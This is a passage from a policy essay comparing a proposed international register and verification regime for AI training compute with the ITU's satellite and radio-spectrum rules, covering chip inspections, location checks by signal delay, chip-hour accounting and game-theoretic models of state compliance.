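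States would also have to decide what to publish. The ITU puts satellite notices on its website within 30 days, before it has even checked whether they are complete. Companies would resist this for chips, because an exact inventory would give away their plans and help thieves and saboteurs. Arms control offers a compromise. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons through a classified side agreement. A compute filing along these lines might look like this:

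| Information | Required by Scher and colleagues | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | Public: country and region; member states: exact site |
| Chip type and number | Yes | Public: national totals; member states: each site |
| Serial numbers | Where available | Register staff and inspectors |
| Connections between chips | Yes | Register staff and inspectors |
| Electrical power | No | Public |
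| Owner and operator | No | Public, except for military sites |

Military sites would be the hardest to include. Scher and colleagues don't exempt them, but allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Their approach is stricter than Article 48, and they acknowledge that some states might think it unfair to treat sites differently. It is still the better starting point, because a government could otherwise train a frontier model in any building it called military.

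The ITU's backlog suggests that the technical body could also fall behind. An inventory of 20 million chips would be manageable, because companies already keep such records and software could combine them. But the body would also have to approve every movement of chips and every training run, even those small enough for 16 H100s to finish in little more than a week. Chips become outdated so quickly that a 14-month delay would waste much of their value. Scher and colleagues consider registering the largest sites first, which would spread the work over time, but they worry that this would give states longer to hide the smaller ones.

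Paper satellites could also have an equivalent in compute allocation. States would be tempted to declare too few chips under a ban, but they would gain by declaring too many if the treaty based each country's share on the chips it already had.

### Notification duties already in law

Some governments already collect parts of this information. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission if training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations. It must do so within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. This duty applies to models offered in Europe, wherever the developer trained them. The Commission publishes a list of these models, and the Act's timetable allows it to fine developers for breaches from 2 August 2026. Developers must document the computing and energy they used, but the Act doesn't create a register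 of chips. The notification threshold is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

Another EU law, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, covers buildings. It requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for very roughly 500 H100s, to report their owner, municipality and installed power each year, among other things. The EU publishes the results only in aggregate and exempts sites used for defence. Even with both sets of reports, officials couldn't tell which building a company had used to train a particular model.

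The United States came closer to a compute register. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report its location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A government can quickly end a register that depends on its own orders, which is an argument for a treaty, although states can withdraw from treaties too.

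### What there would be to coordinate

Satellite coordination starts with a calculation of who might suffer interference. Data centres don't interfere with one another, so a compute register could do without coordination. The ITU has a simpler procedure for satellite networks that don't need coordination, in which the Bureau publishes a general description of the network and other administrations have four months to comment. According to Article 9, the main purpose is to inform everyone of developments in space radio. A similar procedure would suit states that mostly wanted early warning of one another's large projects.

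If each country had a fixed share, the register's staff could check the new cluster simply by adding it to the country's total and comparing the result with its quota. Other states would have nothing to negotiate unless the country wanted to buy or borrow part of their shares.

Scher and colleagues' rules for training runs come closer to coordination. Before any run above 10^22 operations, the government must report the training code, the data and the expected number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. Under ITU rules a member's silence eventually counts as consent, but here a run could not go ahead without the inspectors' written approval. An administration can also insist on recording a satellite despite objections, whereas the draft's article on training gives a developer no way to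 override a refusal.

The inspectors would work from a list of permitted training methods, but the article doesn't limit their reasons for refusing, so either country could hold up a rival's harmless project. ITU members have less room to do this because an objector has to show which of its own assignments are at risk. Scher and colleagues accept serious drawbacks because they believe superintelligence could kill everyone. States that only wanted to divide compute fairly would have little reason to give the United States and China a veto.

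### Data centres in orbit

The ITU would receive filings for some AI data centres if companies put them in space. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as AI data centres, five times as many as in the filing that Maniewicz described to the Board. The United States would have to file with the ITU for the satellites' radio links.

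Other states would learn the satellites' number, orbits and radio frequencies from such a filing, but not what chips the satellites carry or how much electricity they have to run them, because Appendix 4 doesn't require those details. They couldn't infer much about the computing from the radio data either, since a group of satellites could train a model for weeks while exchanging little with the ground. SpaceX plans to connect the satellites mainly by laser, which the Radio Regulations don't cover because they apply only to frequencies below 3,000 GHz.

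Scher and colleagues' definition would cover these satellites better than the ITU's rules do. If their lasers carried more than 25 gigabits a second, the satellites would count as one cluster even if no single satellite held 16 H100s. But they would be hard to inspect. The draft requires physical access to declared sites and suggests that inspectors be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. A treaty with that condition would have to keep large clusters out of orbit or accept some form of remote inspection.

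## Checking that a registered entry is real

The ITU has long had trouble with paper satellites, which are filings with no real satellite behind them. An administration can use one to hold an orbital position for a project it may never build, or to make a competitor negotiate over interference that will never happen. Since the 1990s, states have added several rules to remove these entries.

### Deadlines for satellites

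An administration loses its assignments if it doesn't bring them into use within the seven-year limit. Since 1997, it has also had to give the Bureau certain details for most communications satellites: the names of the manufacturer and launch company, the contract dates, and the expected delivery and launch windows. This exposes filings with no project behind them, although the Bureau relies on the administration's own account of the contracts.

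An operator needs a real satellite to bring an assignment into use. For a geostationary network, the satellite must be able to transmit or receive on the registered frequencies, and the operator must keep it at the registered position for 90 days in a row. The satellite doesn't need to have any customers. The administration then has 30 days to tell the Bureau. States added the 90-day requirement in 2012 because an operator could otherwise claim a position by stopping a satellite there briefly, then move it to claim the next. Since 2015, administrations have also had to disclose whether they used the same satellite to claim another position in the previous three years.

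One satellite is enough to bring a whole constellation into use, which used to make it easy to hold rights for thousands. In 2019 states added milestones for constellations in certain bands. The operator must have 10 per cent of its satellites in orbit within two years after the end of the seven-year limit, 50 per cent within five years and all of them within seven. If it misses a milestone, its administration must cut the registered number to at most ten times the number in orbit at the first milestone, twice that number at the second, or the actual number at the third.

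Under these rules, a constellation of 200,000 satellites, the size of the filing Maniewicz described to the Board, would need 20,000 in orbit nine years after the filing, 100,000 after twelve and all 200,000 after fourteen. If the operator had launched only 5,000 by the ninth year, the entry would shrink to 50,000, still ten times the number launched. Until then, everyone else would have had to plan around all 200,000.

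The Board can extend the seven-year limit if the delay is outside the administration's control, or if another satellite due to fly on the same rocket is late. In March 2026 its agenda included requests from seven countries. Canada also wanted more time to reach the first milestone for its MULTUS constellation. ITU's *Minutes of the 100th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) list the same subject for November 2025. Japan had lost a satellite when its H3 rocket failed in December 2025. It sent letters from the space agency and two manufacturers, and asked for a deadline that allowed 62 days for bad weather. The Board dislikes adding spare time to a deadline, so one member suggested treating the 62 days as a launch window, and Japan got the date it had asked for.

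### Two entries that the Bureau questioned

Under No. 13.6 of the Radio Regulations, the Bureau can question an entry in the Master Register when reliable information suggests that nobody is using the assignment, or that the station doesn't match its registered description. The administration has three months to answer. If it doesn't, the Bureau sends two reminders a month apart and then asks the Board to cancel the entry. The Bureau began applying this provision systematically to geostationary networks after 2009, in response to paper satellites, and gradually extended it to other orbits.

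KSU_CUBESAT, a Saudi Arabian network, was an easy case. Its entry's period of validity ended on 22 March 2025, and the Bureau asked Saudi Arabia for evidence that the network was still operating. It got no reply, sent reminders in October and November, and announced in January 2026 that it would seek cancellation. The Board agreed in March, a year after the expiry date. The only evidence ITU records in the minutes is the date in the register and Saudi Arabia's failure to reply. The Bureau did not have to prove that the satellite had stopped working, because the burden of proof was on the holder.

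CENTISPACE-2, a Chinese constellation, was a harder case. China had registered it at an altitude of 975 km and had until 11 September 2025 to bring it into use. In July 2025, China told the Bureau that it had done so almost three years earlier with a single satellite. The Bureau noticed that this satellite was at about 700 km. It suggested cancelling the frequency bands that required coordination and correcting the altitude for the remaining bands.

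China replied in December that the satellite's propulsion system had failed after launch. China had launched ten more in January 2025, tested them for about six months at 640 km, and then started raising them by at most 2 km a day. They got close enough to 975 km on 7 January 2026, almost four months late. At that speed, a climb of 335 km takes at least 168 days, so to arrive on time they would have had to start climbing by late March 2025, when China was still testing them.

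By the time the Board met, the satellites matched the entry, and cancelling it would have made the register less accurate. The Bureau proposed recording the launch date as the date of bringing into use. Two Board members objected because the Board had repeatedly told other administrations to allow time for satellites to climb to their registered altitude. No rule stated how far a satellite of this kind could be from that altitude, and the Bureau had suspended work on such a rule because member states showed little enthusiasm. The Board chose 11 September 2025, the last day allowed, as the date of bringing into use, although the satellites were still climbing then.

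The Bureau was similarly forgiving with COURIER-3, a German system. Germany reported that it had suspended operations in November 2024, when two satellites left orbit. The Bureau found that the satellites had been more than 100 km from their registered altitude since March. Germany accepted the earlier date, and the Bureau let it keep the full three years that the rules allow for a suspension because Germany had acted in good faith.

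The Bureau could make these checks without inspectors because the register contained an altitude, and outsiders can measure a satellite's actual altitude. The US military, for instance, publishes orbital data for most of the objects it tracks. Nobody can count the chips in a data centre from outside, so a compute register would need access to the building or instruments that report from it.

### Counting chips

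Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physical inspections immediately (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). International inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure declared chips weren't removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates inspection as usable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

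Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on the list instead of all of them. If 1 per cent of a site's registered serial numbers belonged to chips that weren't there, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). The same sample size would work for a site with 10,000 chips or a million.

A visit would show inspectors which chips a company uses, how it connects and cools them, and how much room it has to expand. Competitors would like to know all of this, but inspectors could count the chips without seeing any code, data or models. The visit also wouldn't show them what the company did with the chips after the inspectors left.

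### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, half of that time is available for each direction:

200,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

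The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km of the server, and probably closer, because cables don't run straight and equipment adds delay. Signals travel faster through the air, at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious inspector would use 1,500 km instead to allow for a radio or laser link. If the server were in Singapore, either distance would rule out Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is almost 2,000 km away. Servers in other directions would narrow the area further.

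An operator can add delay to a signal but can't remove it, so a chip can appear farther from a server than it is but not nearer. However, someone who extracted the chip's key could install it in an ordinary computer near the server, and that computer would answer while the chip worked in another country. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. According to the paper, the software version is close to ready, but versions with strong tamper protection still need research. The method reveals much less than an inspection, because other countries need only learn a chip's general location.

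That location is approximate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back over fibre. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to identify the country in most cases, but the centres of Singapore and Johor Bahru in Malaysia are less than 20 miles apart. If each country had its own share of compute, an inspector might have to visit to find out which country's share a chip counted against.

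### Nvidia's software and American law

Nvidia already uses a version of this method. Its location software began as an option for customers and indicated which country a chip was in, according to Wccftech. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a wider programme to oversee how customers use its technology. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to run a free tool called Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. Nvidia also plans to send inspectors to sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

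Fleet Intelligence combines server data with signal delay and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI estimates exist. Nvidia hasn't said when the tracking requirement will start.

Nvidia's tool monitors chips as well as locating them. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's machines sends information about the chips to a cloud service, which keeps an inventory of them, monitors them for faults and checks their integrity cryptographically. This is useful for an exporter that wants to know where its products went. It would be less acceptable as the basis of an international register, because other governments would have to trust an American company with the data and because it doesn't cover Huawei's chips.

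American law doesn't yet require location checks on exported AI chips, but it may soon. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders have agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the leaders needed on 3 December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It was his first signal of support for the measures, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes.

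In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, but Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes Foster's account easy to believe.

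The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location signals and "periodic" audits, and would allow the department up to a year to impose them. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first, so visits should be random or at very short notice. An operator could also show the same chips to auditors at two sites, much as satellite operators once used one satellite to claim several orbital positions. Frequent location signals would make both tricks harder.

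Beijing has called the plan to put the three measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A treaty might reuse the technology, but China would have good reason to distrust a tracking system that the United States had built to deny it chips.

### Checking what chips are doing

The location and number of chips are enough to check a country's share, but not to check whether someone has exceeded a limit on training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts to find out how states could check the use of thousands of chips without stealing one another's models, data or code. They describe security features on the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like electricity use, as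 well as whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work.

Many AI chips already have some of the security features needed to verify how they are used. Secure boot checks a chip's basic software when the chip starts. Confidential computing shields a program from the machine's owner and can certify which program is running. With further development, a chip could record its work and prove, for example, that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the model. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the inspecting country would have to trust a chip that a foreign supplier might have designed to report falsely, and owners might need to replace chips whose security is poor.

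An H100 counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, which would take another four years to become widespread enough. If the companies started at the end of 2026, a treaty could first rely on the mechanisms between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

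Network taps could work with existing chips. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange data about changes to the model, so a device on the cables can compare this traffic with the operator's declared work. The traffic could reveal the model itself, which makes taps the most intrusive of these checks. Both sides would need to examine the devices beforehand and analyse the data on a small cluster that both trusted. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

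One such design puts a secure processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed the design as needing research.

They also suggest a cruder measure that discloses almost no information. Inspectors could let chips exchange data quickly within groups of 128 but limit each group's outside connection, leaving enough capacity to send text to customers but too little to train efficiently with other groups. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, plus physical access and monitoring. The limit will probably become less effective, since companies have already begun training models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) over ordinary internet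 connections between continents.

Power meters can already be used for rough checks. They show how hard a site is working, so a rival could learn from the readings when a company was busy, but not what its model contained. Classifiers that combine power readings with network and processor data have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests where operators didn't disguise their work. Researchers haven't systematically tested them on operators who do, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for power readings alone.

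### Accounting for chip-hours

Inspectors could combine these measurements to account for how a data centre spent its time. The operator keeps a record of every job, and inspectors check the record by repeating parts of randomly chosen jobs on a trusted cluster. They then subtract the confirmed chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) from the site's total. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

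A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in both Miotti and Wasil's treaty and the one by Scher and colleagues, would take about 690,000 of them, or 3.2 per cent. Inspectors would therefore have to account for almost 97 per cent of the site's work. The table gives the share of a site's 90-day total that would be enough for a secret run:

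| Chips at the site | Run of 10^24 operations | Run of 10^25 | Run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | not possible in 90 days | not possible in 90 days |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 32% | not possible in 90 days |
| 100,000 | 0.32% | 3.2% | 32% |

Inspectors could accept fairly rough accounts if the ceiling were high, but with a ceiling of 10^24 operations, a small error at a large site could hide a violation. They would also have to add up the unexplained chip time from different sites because, Scher and Thiergart warn, groups of around 5,000 chips could train a model together. If China's 1.1 million chips each worked at the speed of an H100, an unexplained 1 per cent of their time would be enough for 10^24 operations in less than three days and 10^26 in almost nine months.

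Operators could cheat by exaggerating how long a legitimate job took and using the spare time for something else. To catch this, inspectors need to know how efficiently the job could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with detecting code and data designed to pass when inspectors repeat only part of a job. The method also requires companies to hand over samples of real code, data and models. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust with such material "a tall order".

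### Claiming too much and declaring too little

Paper satellites are register entries for satellites that don't exist, whereas a cap on compute would tempt holders to declare less than they have. Auditors test for false entries by picking an entry from the list and looking for the object, and for omissions by picking an object and looking for it on the list.

Checks under No. 13.6 start with a registered entry and look for the object it describes, as does the sample of 300 serial numbers. If a company declared 10,000 chips and kept another 2,000 in the next hall, every chip in the sample would be where the register placed it. To find the extra chips, inspectors would need access to every hall so that they could choose machines from the floor and look up their serial numbers in the register. A meter on the building's main electricity supply could also reveal the extra chips, but a meter on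 the declared machines would miss them.

Cancelling an entry is a sensible penalty for a paper satellite because its holder loses the position it was trying to keep, but it would not penalize someone hiding chips, who never wanted an entry. A compute register could still put the burden of proof on the holder, as the Bureau did with KSU_CUBESAT, by counting anything unexplained against the country's quota. Under Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 10 megawatts that an operator refused to explain would count as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Operators with only ordinary servers would then have a reason to let inspectors in, although the rule could apply only to buildings the inspectors knew about.

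## What interference does for compliance, and what compute lacks

Inspectors can't check a data centre that nobody has told them about. Radio authorities have this problem less often, because an unregistered transmitter usually disturbs someone, who then complains. Interference helps enforce the rules because it can spoil the offender's own reception, and it alerts the victim, gives investigators a signal to trace, and provides evidence for a complaint.

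A broadcaster has its own reason to avoid a busy frequency, because its listeners would hear the other station too. Henrich-Franke (2011), in *Property rights on a Cold War battlefield*, found that the ITU relied on this self-interest in post-war Europe. The board that kept the register couldn't stop a station or delete its entry without permission from the station's government, but governments wanted clear reception for their own stations. The harm from interference is uneven, though. A powerful transmitter can drown out a weak one and lose little, and a jammer, which transmits to block someone else's signal, loses nothing unless it also blocks its own side's receivers.

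Victims notice interference quickly because any receiver in use can detect it, but at first they don't know the cause. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Satellite Systems* (2016) lists equipment failure, human error and badly pointed antennas among the causes, alongside piracy and hostile attempts to block a service.

According to ITU (2016), authorities can find illegal stations and other infringements by comparing a signal's measured frequency, bandwidth and strength with the licences they have issued. A victim of interference doesn't have to prove intent, because the definition of harmful interference covers accidents as well as deliberate acts.

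### Finding a transmitter

The simplest way to find a transmitter is to measure the direction of its signal from two places and see where the lines cross, as CRFS's *Principles of Geolocation Techniques* explains. A receiver can measure the direction with a pair of antennas. Unless the signal comes from straight ahead, it reaches one antenna slightly before the other, so the two receive the wave at different points in its cycle. The angle θ from straight ahead follows from this phase difference:

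sin θ = (phase difference ÷ 360°) × (wavelength ÷ distance between antennas)

An FM station at 100 MHz has a wavelength of 3 metres. If the antennas are 1.5 metres apart and the phase difference is 90°, then sin θ = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the signal arrives at 30°. An error of one degree would move the estimated line to the station by about 1.7 km at a distance of 100 km, so someone may still have to search the area with a portable receiver.

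This doesn't work when the offender is transmitting up to a communications satellite, because the signal reaches monitoring stations from the satellite. But a ground antenna aimed at one satellite usually spills a little of its signal onto a neighbouring one, so each satellite relays a copy. Thales Alenia Space (2013), a satellite manufacturer, describes how a monitoring station can compare the two copies. They arrive at different times because they travel different distances, and at slightly different frequencies because the satellites are moving. Each difference narrows the transmitter's location to a curve on the ground, and the transmitter is where the two curves cross. The station also needs a reference transmitter at a known location.

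Haworth, Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Interference localization for EUTELSAT satellites*, predicted that pairs of EUTELSAT satellites could locate interference to within tens of kilometres. Satellites in low orbit move much faster relative to the ground, which makes the frequency differences larger. RNT Foundation's *Find GNSS Interference w/in 100m from Low Earth Orbit* reports research on using low-orbit satellites to find devices that jam satellite navigation, and its headline gives an accuracy of 100 metres. But the foundation, an advocacy group, points out that the information is useful only if it reaches someone with the will, the legal authority and the means to stop the jamming.

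### Monitoring stations that states volunteer

The ITU's international monitoring system consists of stations that administrations choose to contribute. The first regional station opened in Brussels in 1930, and the 1947 conference at Atlantic City laid the foundation for the worldwide system. Each participating administration or group names a central office to receive requests and send back results. ITU's *List of International Monitoring Stations* (2025) gives contact details for these offices so that they can reach one another quickly when harmful interference occurs.

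When an administration asks for help with interference, the Bureau asks well-placed stations to locate the source, then contacts the administration that appears responsible. It may also ask for signal strength measurements if it is unclear how harmful the interference is. For satellites, states can report cases through an online system, and ITU (2022) says that checking a located source against the database of reports normally leads to a prompt resolution.

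The Bureau also looks for unauthorised stations before anyone complains, through campaigns that usually last a week and cover bands reserved for safety services. Since 1987 states have monitored a narrow band around 406 MHz used by emergency beacons. A beacon may be silent for years, so without monitoring its owner might discover interference only when a distress signal failed to reach rescuers.

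Monitoring coverage is patchy, and the ITU keeps urging states in poorly covered regions to set up stations. Satellite monitoring is so expensive that some European countries share facilities, according to ITU (2019). By October 2016, only three administrations had agreed to make satellite measurements for the ITU. Oman signed in July 2022, and the ITU has since added Greece.

### What compute has instead

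A secret training run doesn't set off any of this. Other things could do some of the same work:

| Effect | Radio | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the offender | Its own reception may suffer | None from the computing itself |
| Alert | Victims notice the interference | Whistleblowers, intelligence work, or a released model |
| Location | Investigators trace the signal | Signal delay for chips that cooperate; otherwise signs such as power use |
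| Evidence | Outsiders can measure the signal | Job records and meters at declared sites; little elsewhere until inspectors get in |

The location checks that Nvidia is introducing are the closest replacement for interference, but they depend on software that the operator has agreed to run. A jammer can't opt out of direction finding, because a signal strong enough to block a receiver is also strong enough for someone nearby to measure.

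A developer hiding a training run might have to split the work between sites or pay smugglers' prices for chips. But these burdens come from avoiding inspectors, so they would largely disappear without inspections. Interference, by contrast, degrades a broadcast on a busy frequency whether or not anyone enforces the rules.

### Coordination and collaboration

The political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) argued in *Coordination and collaboration* that agreements between states to solve coordination problems enforce themselves, while agreements to solve collaboration problems need ways to monitor cheating and ensure compliance.

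Coordination problems arise when states want to avoid the same bad outcome. Suppose two broadcasters can each use frequency 1 or frequency 2, and frequency 1 reaches more listeners. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B uses frequency 1 | B uses frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses frequency 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A uses frequency 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If A has frequency 1 and B has frequency 2, neither gains by moving. B would prefer to have frequency 1 to itself, but if it moves there while A stays, B's payoff falls from 2 to 0. Once they have settled who uses which frequency, both have reason to keep to the arrangement without inspectors.

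In a later version of the argument, Stein wrote in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) that a state which breaks such an arrangement "hurts only itself". That isn't quite right for radio, because A's payoff also falls to 0 when B moves. That harm matters because it makes A complain.

Collaboration problems arise when each state would gain by cheating. Suppose A and B agree to limit training runs, and either could exceed the limit in secret:

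| | B keeps to the limit | B trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A trains in secret | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one more point by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both cheat, each gets 2 points, but if both comply, each gets 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Stein applied to arms control. He concluded that arms control agreements must define cheating explicitly, ensure others can observe it, and specify how to verify compliance. A limit on compute would need the same provisions.

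### Who gets the better frequency

Even in the broadcasters' game, A and B disagree about who should have frequency 1. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that the politics of global communications is mostly about disputes of this kind. States have many possible arrangements that they couldn't change without making at least one of them worse off, and they fight over which of these to choose. He thought relative power explained the results better than clever institutional design did. In his account, dividing up the spectrum caused little conflict until the 1970s, when new technologies changed what states wanted and how hard they could bargain.

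Stein noticed a similar change among poorer states. Some found the radio band already full and chose to broadcast despite the interference rather than stay off the air, hoping the other broadcaster would give up. They had no clear reception to lose, so the usual penalty for causing interference didn't deter them. They called for planned shares to replace what Stein called "coordination for the powerful".

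Europe's 1948 Copenhagen plan for long-wave and medium-wave broadcasting shows how uneven that penalty can be. States asked for about 500 places, but the plan had only 246. The United States, which was broadcasting from occupied Germany, thought its allotment was too small and refused to carry out the plan. Britain and France tried to change its mind, and some European countries offered to share their frequencies, but it still refused.

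When the plan took effect in March 1950, American stations at Landshut and Frankfurt transmitted at 1,000 kW on frequencies reserved for the Soviet Union. That summer, according to Henrich-Franke, transmissions from the American zone caused nearly 66 per cent of the interference in Europe that the European Broadcasting Union classed as serious or very serious. The Soviet Union protested at the ITU and, when that failed, began broadcasting outside the plan too.

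Everybody knew where the stations were, and there was plenty of evidence. But the United States was outside the European broadcasting area and had no domestic audience there to protect. Most western European governments had such audiences, and they generally kept to the plan or negotiated for extra frequencies. Ireland, for example, let a German broadcaster use one of its frequencies at low power.

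Krasner counted international broadcasting as an area without an agreed regime, in which strong states did as they pleased, but Henrich-Franke concludes that the rules for European frequencies survived the Cold War. They are partly discussing different things, since the ITU dealt only with the technical side of broadcasting and stayed out of disputes over programme content, including propaganda. Most western European governments behaved as Henrich-Franke describes, while the American stations fit Krasner's account.

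A compute agreement would involve both problems in the tables. The United States and China would first have to agree on who got the larger share, as the states in Krasner's account had to with spectrum. Each would then have an incentive to exceed its share.

### When a state would comply

A state that weighs only costs and benefits will keep to a rule if:

c + pL ≥ g

Here g is what the country would gain by breaking the rule, c is what it would lose from the breach itself, p is the chance that someone would detect the breach, and L is what the country would lose if that happened. Stein counted an arrangement as self-enforcing only when the loss from breaking it was immediate and didn't depend on how others responded. In these terms, c alone has to be at least as large as g.

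The numbers below are illustrative and scaled so that the gain is always 10. L is small because, according to *Harmful Interference to Satellite Systems*, the ITU's rules have "no real enforcement mechanism" apart from procedures for settling disputes.

| | c | p | L | c + pL | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated broadcaster | 8 | 0.95 | 3 | 10.85 | Yes |
| Deliberate jammer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 3 | 3.35 | No |
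| Undeclared training run | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | No |

The broadcaster complies mainly because it would otherwise lose most of its own audience. If it kept that audience, near-certain detection would add an expected loss of only 2.85, far less than its gain. The jammer has no audience to lose, so better monitoring would hardly help. Even with certain detection, the loss L would have to rise from 3 to 9.5 to deter the jammer. Jamming of satellite navigation, in the Baltic and elsewhere, suggests that states often don't face losses of that size. ITU received 5.25 times as many reports in 2024 as in the same period of 2023.

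If the chance of detecting the secret training run stayed at 0.2, L would have to be at least 50 to deter the state. With a chance of 0.5, an L of 20 would be enough. If L were below 10, even perfect detection wouldn't deter the state, so inspections wouldn't work without serious consequences.

The chance of detection also rises with the length of the run. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of noticing a run each month, they would catch a three-month run 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^3) and a twelve-month run 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^12). With an L of 20, a state would risk the short run but not the long one. A developer could stretch a run over a year by using fewer chips, but the smaller site might be harder to notice in any given month.

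Detecting a violation late is much less useful for compute than for radio. Henrich-Franke points out that a completely jammed spectrum could quickly return to order if operators switched off their transmitters and adjusted them. If a data centre is switched off after a training run has finished, the developer still has the model and can copy it. Unless inspectors can find and delete every copy, the penalty has to outweigh a gain that the offender keeps.

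### Is frontier training too big to hide?

One could object that frontier training gives itself away through the model it produces, the electricity it uses or the chips it needs. How convincing this is depends on where states set the limit. The table shows the hardware for a 90-day run on H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, using Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb for power and Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier chips:

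| Size of run in operations | H100s | Power | Share of the world's frontier AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | 0.002% |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 megawatts | 0.02% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | 0.16% |

A power company would notice a new customer that needed 32 megawatts, though it might not know what the computers were doing. A run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in both draft treaties, would need less than 500 kilowatts, the level at which EU data centres must start reporting. So the strictest limits would be the hardest to police from outside. Purchases would reveal little if a developer already owned the chips for ordinary business, and 320 chips would be hard to spot among all those in the world. Finding undeclared sites from their power use and other traces is sometimes possible, but it takes a deliberate search.

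Releasing a model would alert other states to the training run, but only after it was over. The release also wouldn't prove how much compute the developer had used. Because algorithms keep improving, a developer accused of a run of 10^25 operations could claim to have found a better method and stayed within 10^24. A government that wanted a model for its own intelligence service would not need to release it.

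A jammer can't hide its signal from the victim's receiver, because the signal has to reach the receiver to disrupt it. To make training harder to detect, a developer can keep a model unreleased, generate its own electricity and buy chips through intermediaries, and still get what it wanted from the training.

### Would fear of AI be enough?

States might also obey a limit because they feared what a larger model could do. This fear would increase c in the compliance condition. If a government thought a forbidden run had a 2 per cent chance of causing it damage worth 1,000 on the scale above, c would be 20, twice the gain, and the government would comply even if nobody was watching.

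But governments would have to believe this about their own developers as well as their rivals'. A government that trusted its own precautions might see a small c for itself and a large danger from everyone else. That fear would increase g by making it more anxious to get a powerful model first. Experience also makes the lower limits less frightening to exceed, since GPT-4 was well over the draft treaties' ceiling and no catastrophe followed.

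Suppose, though, that both states really were afraid and would rather keep to the limit as long as the other did too:

| | B keeps to the limit | B trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
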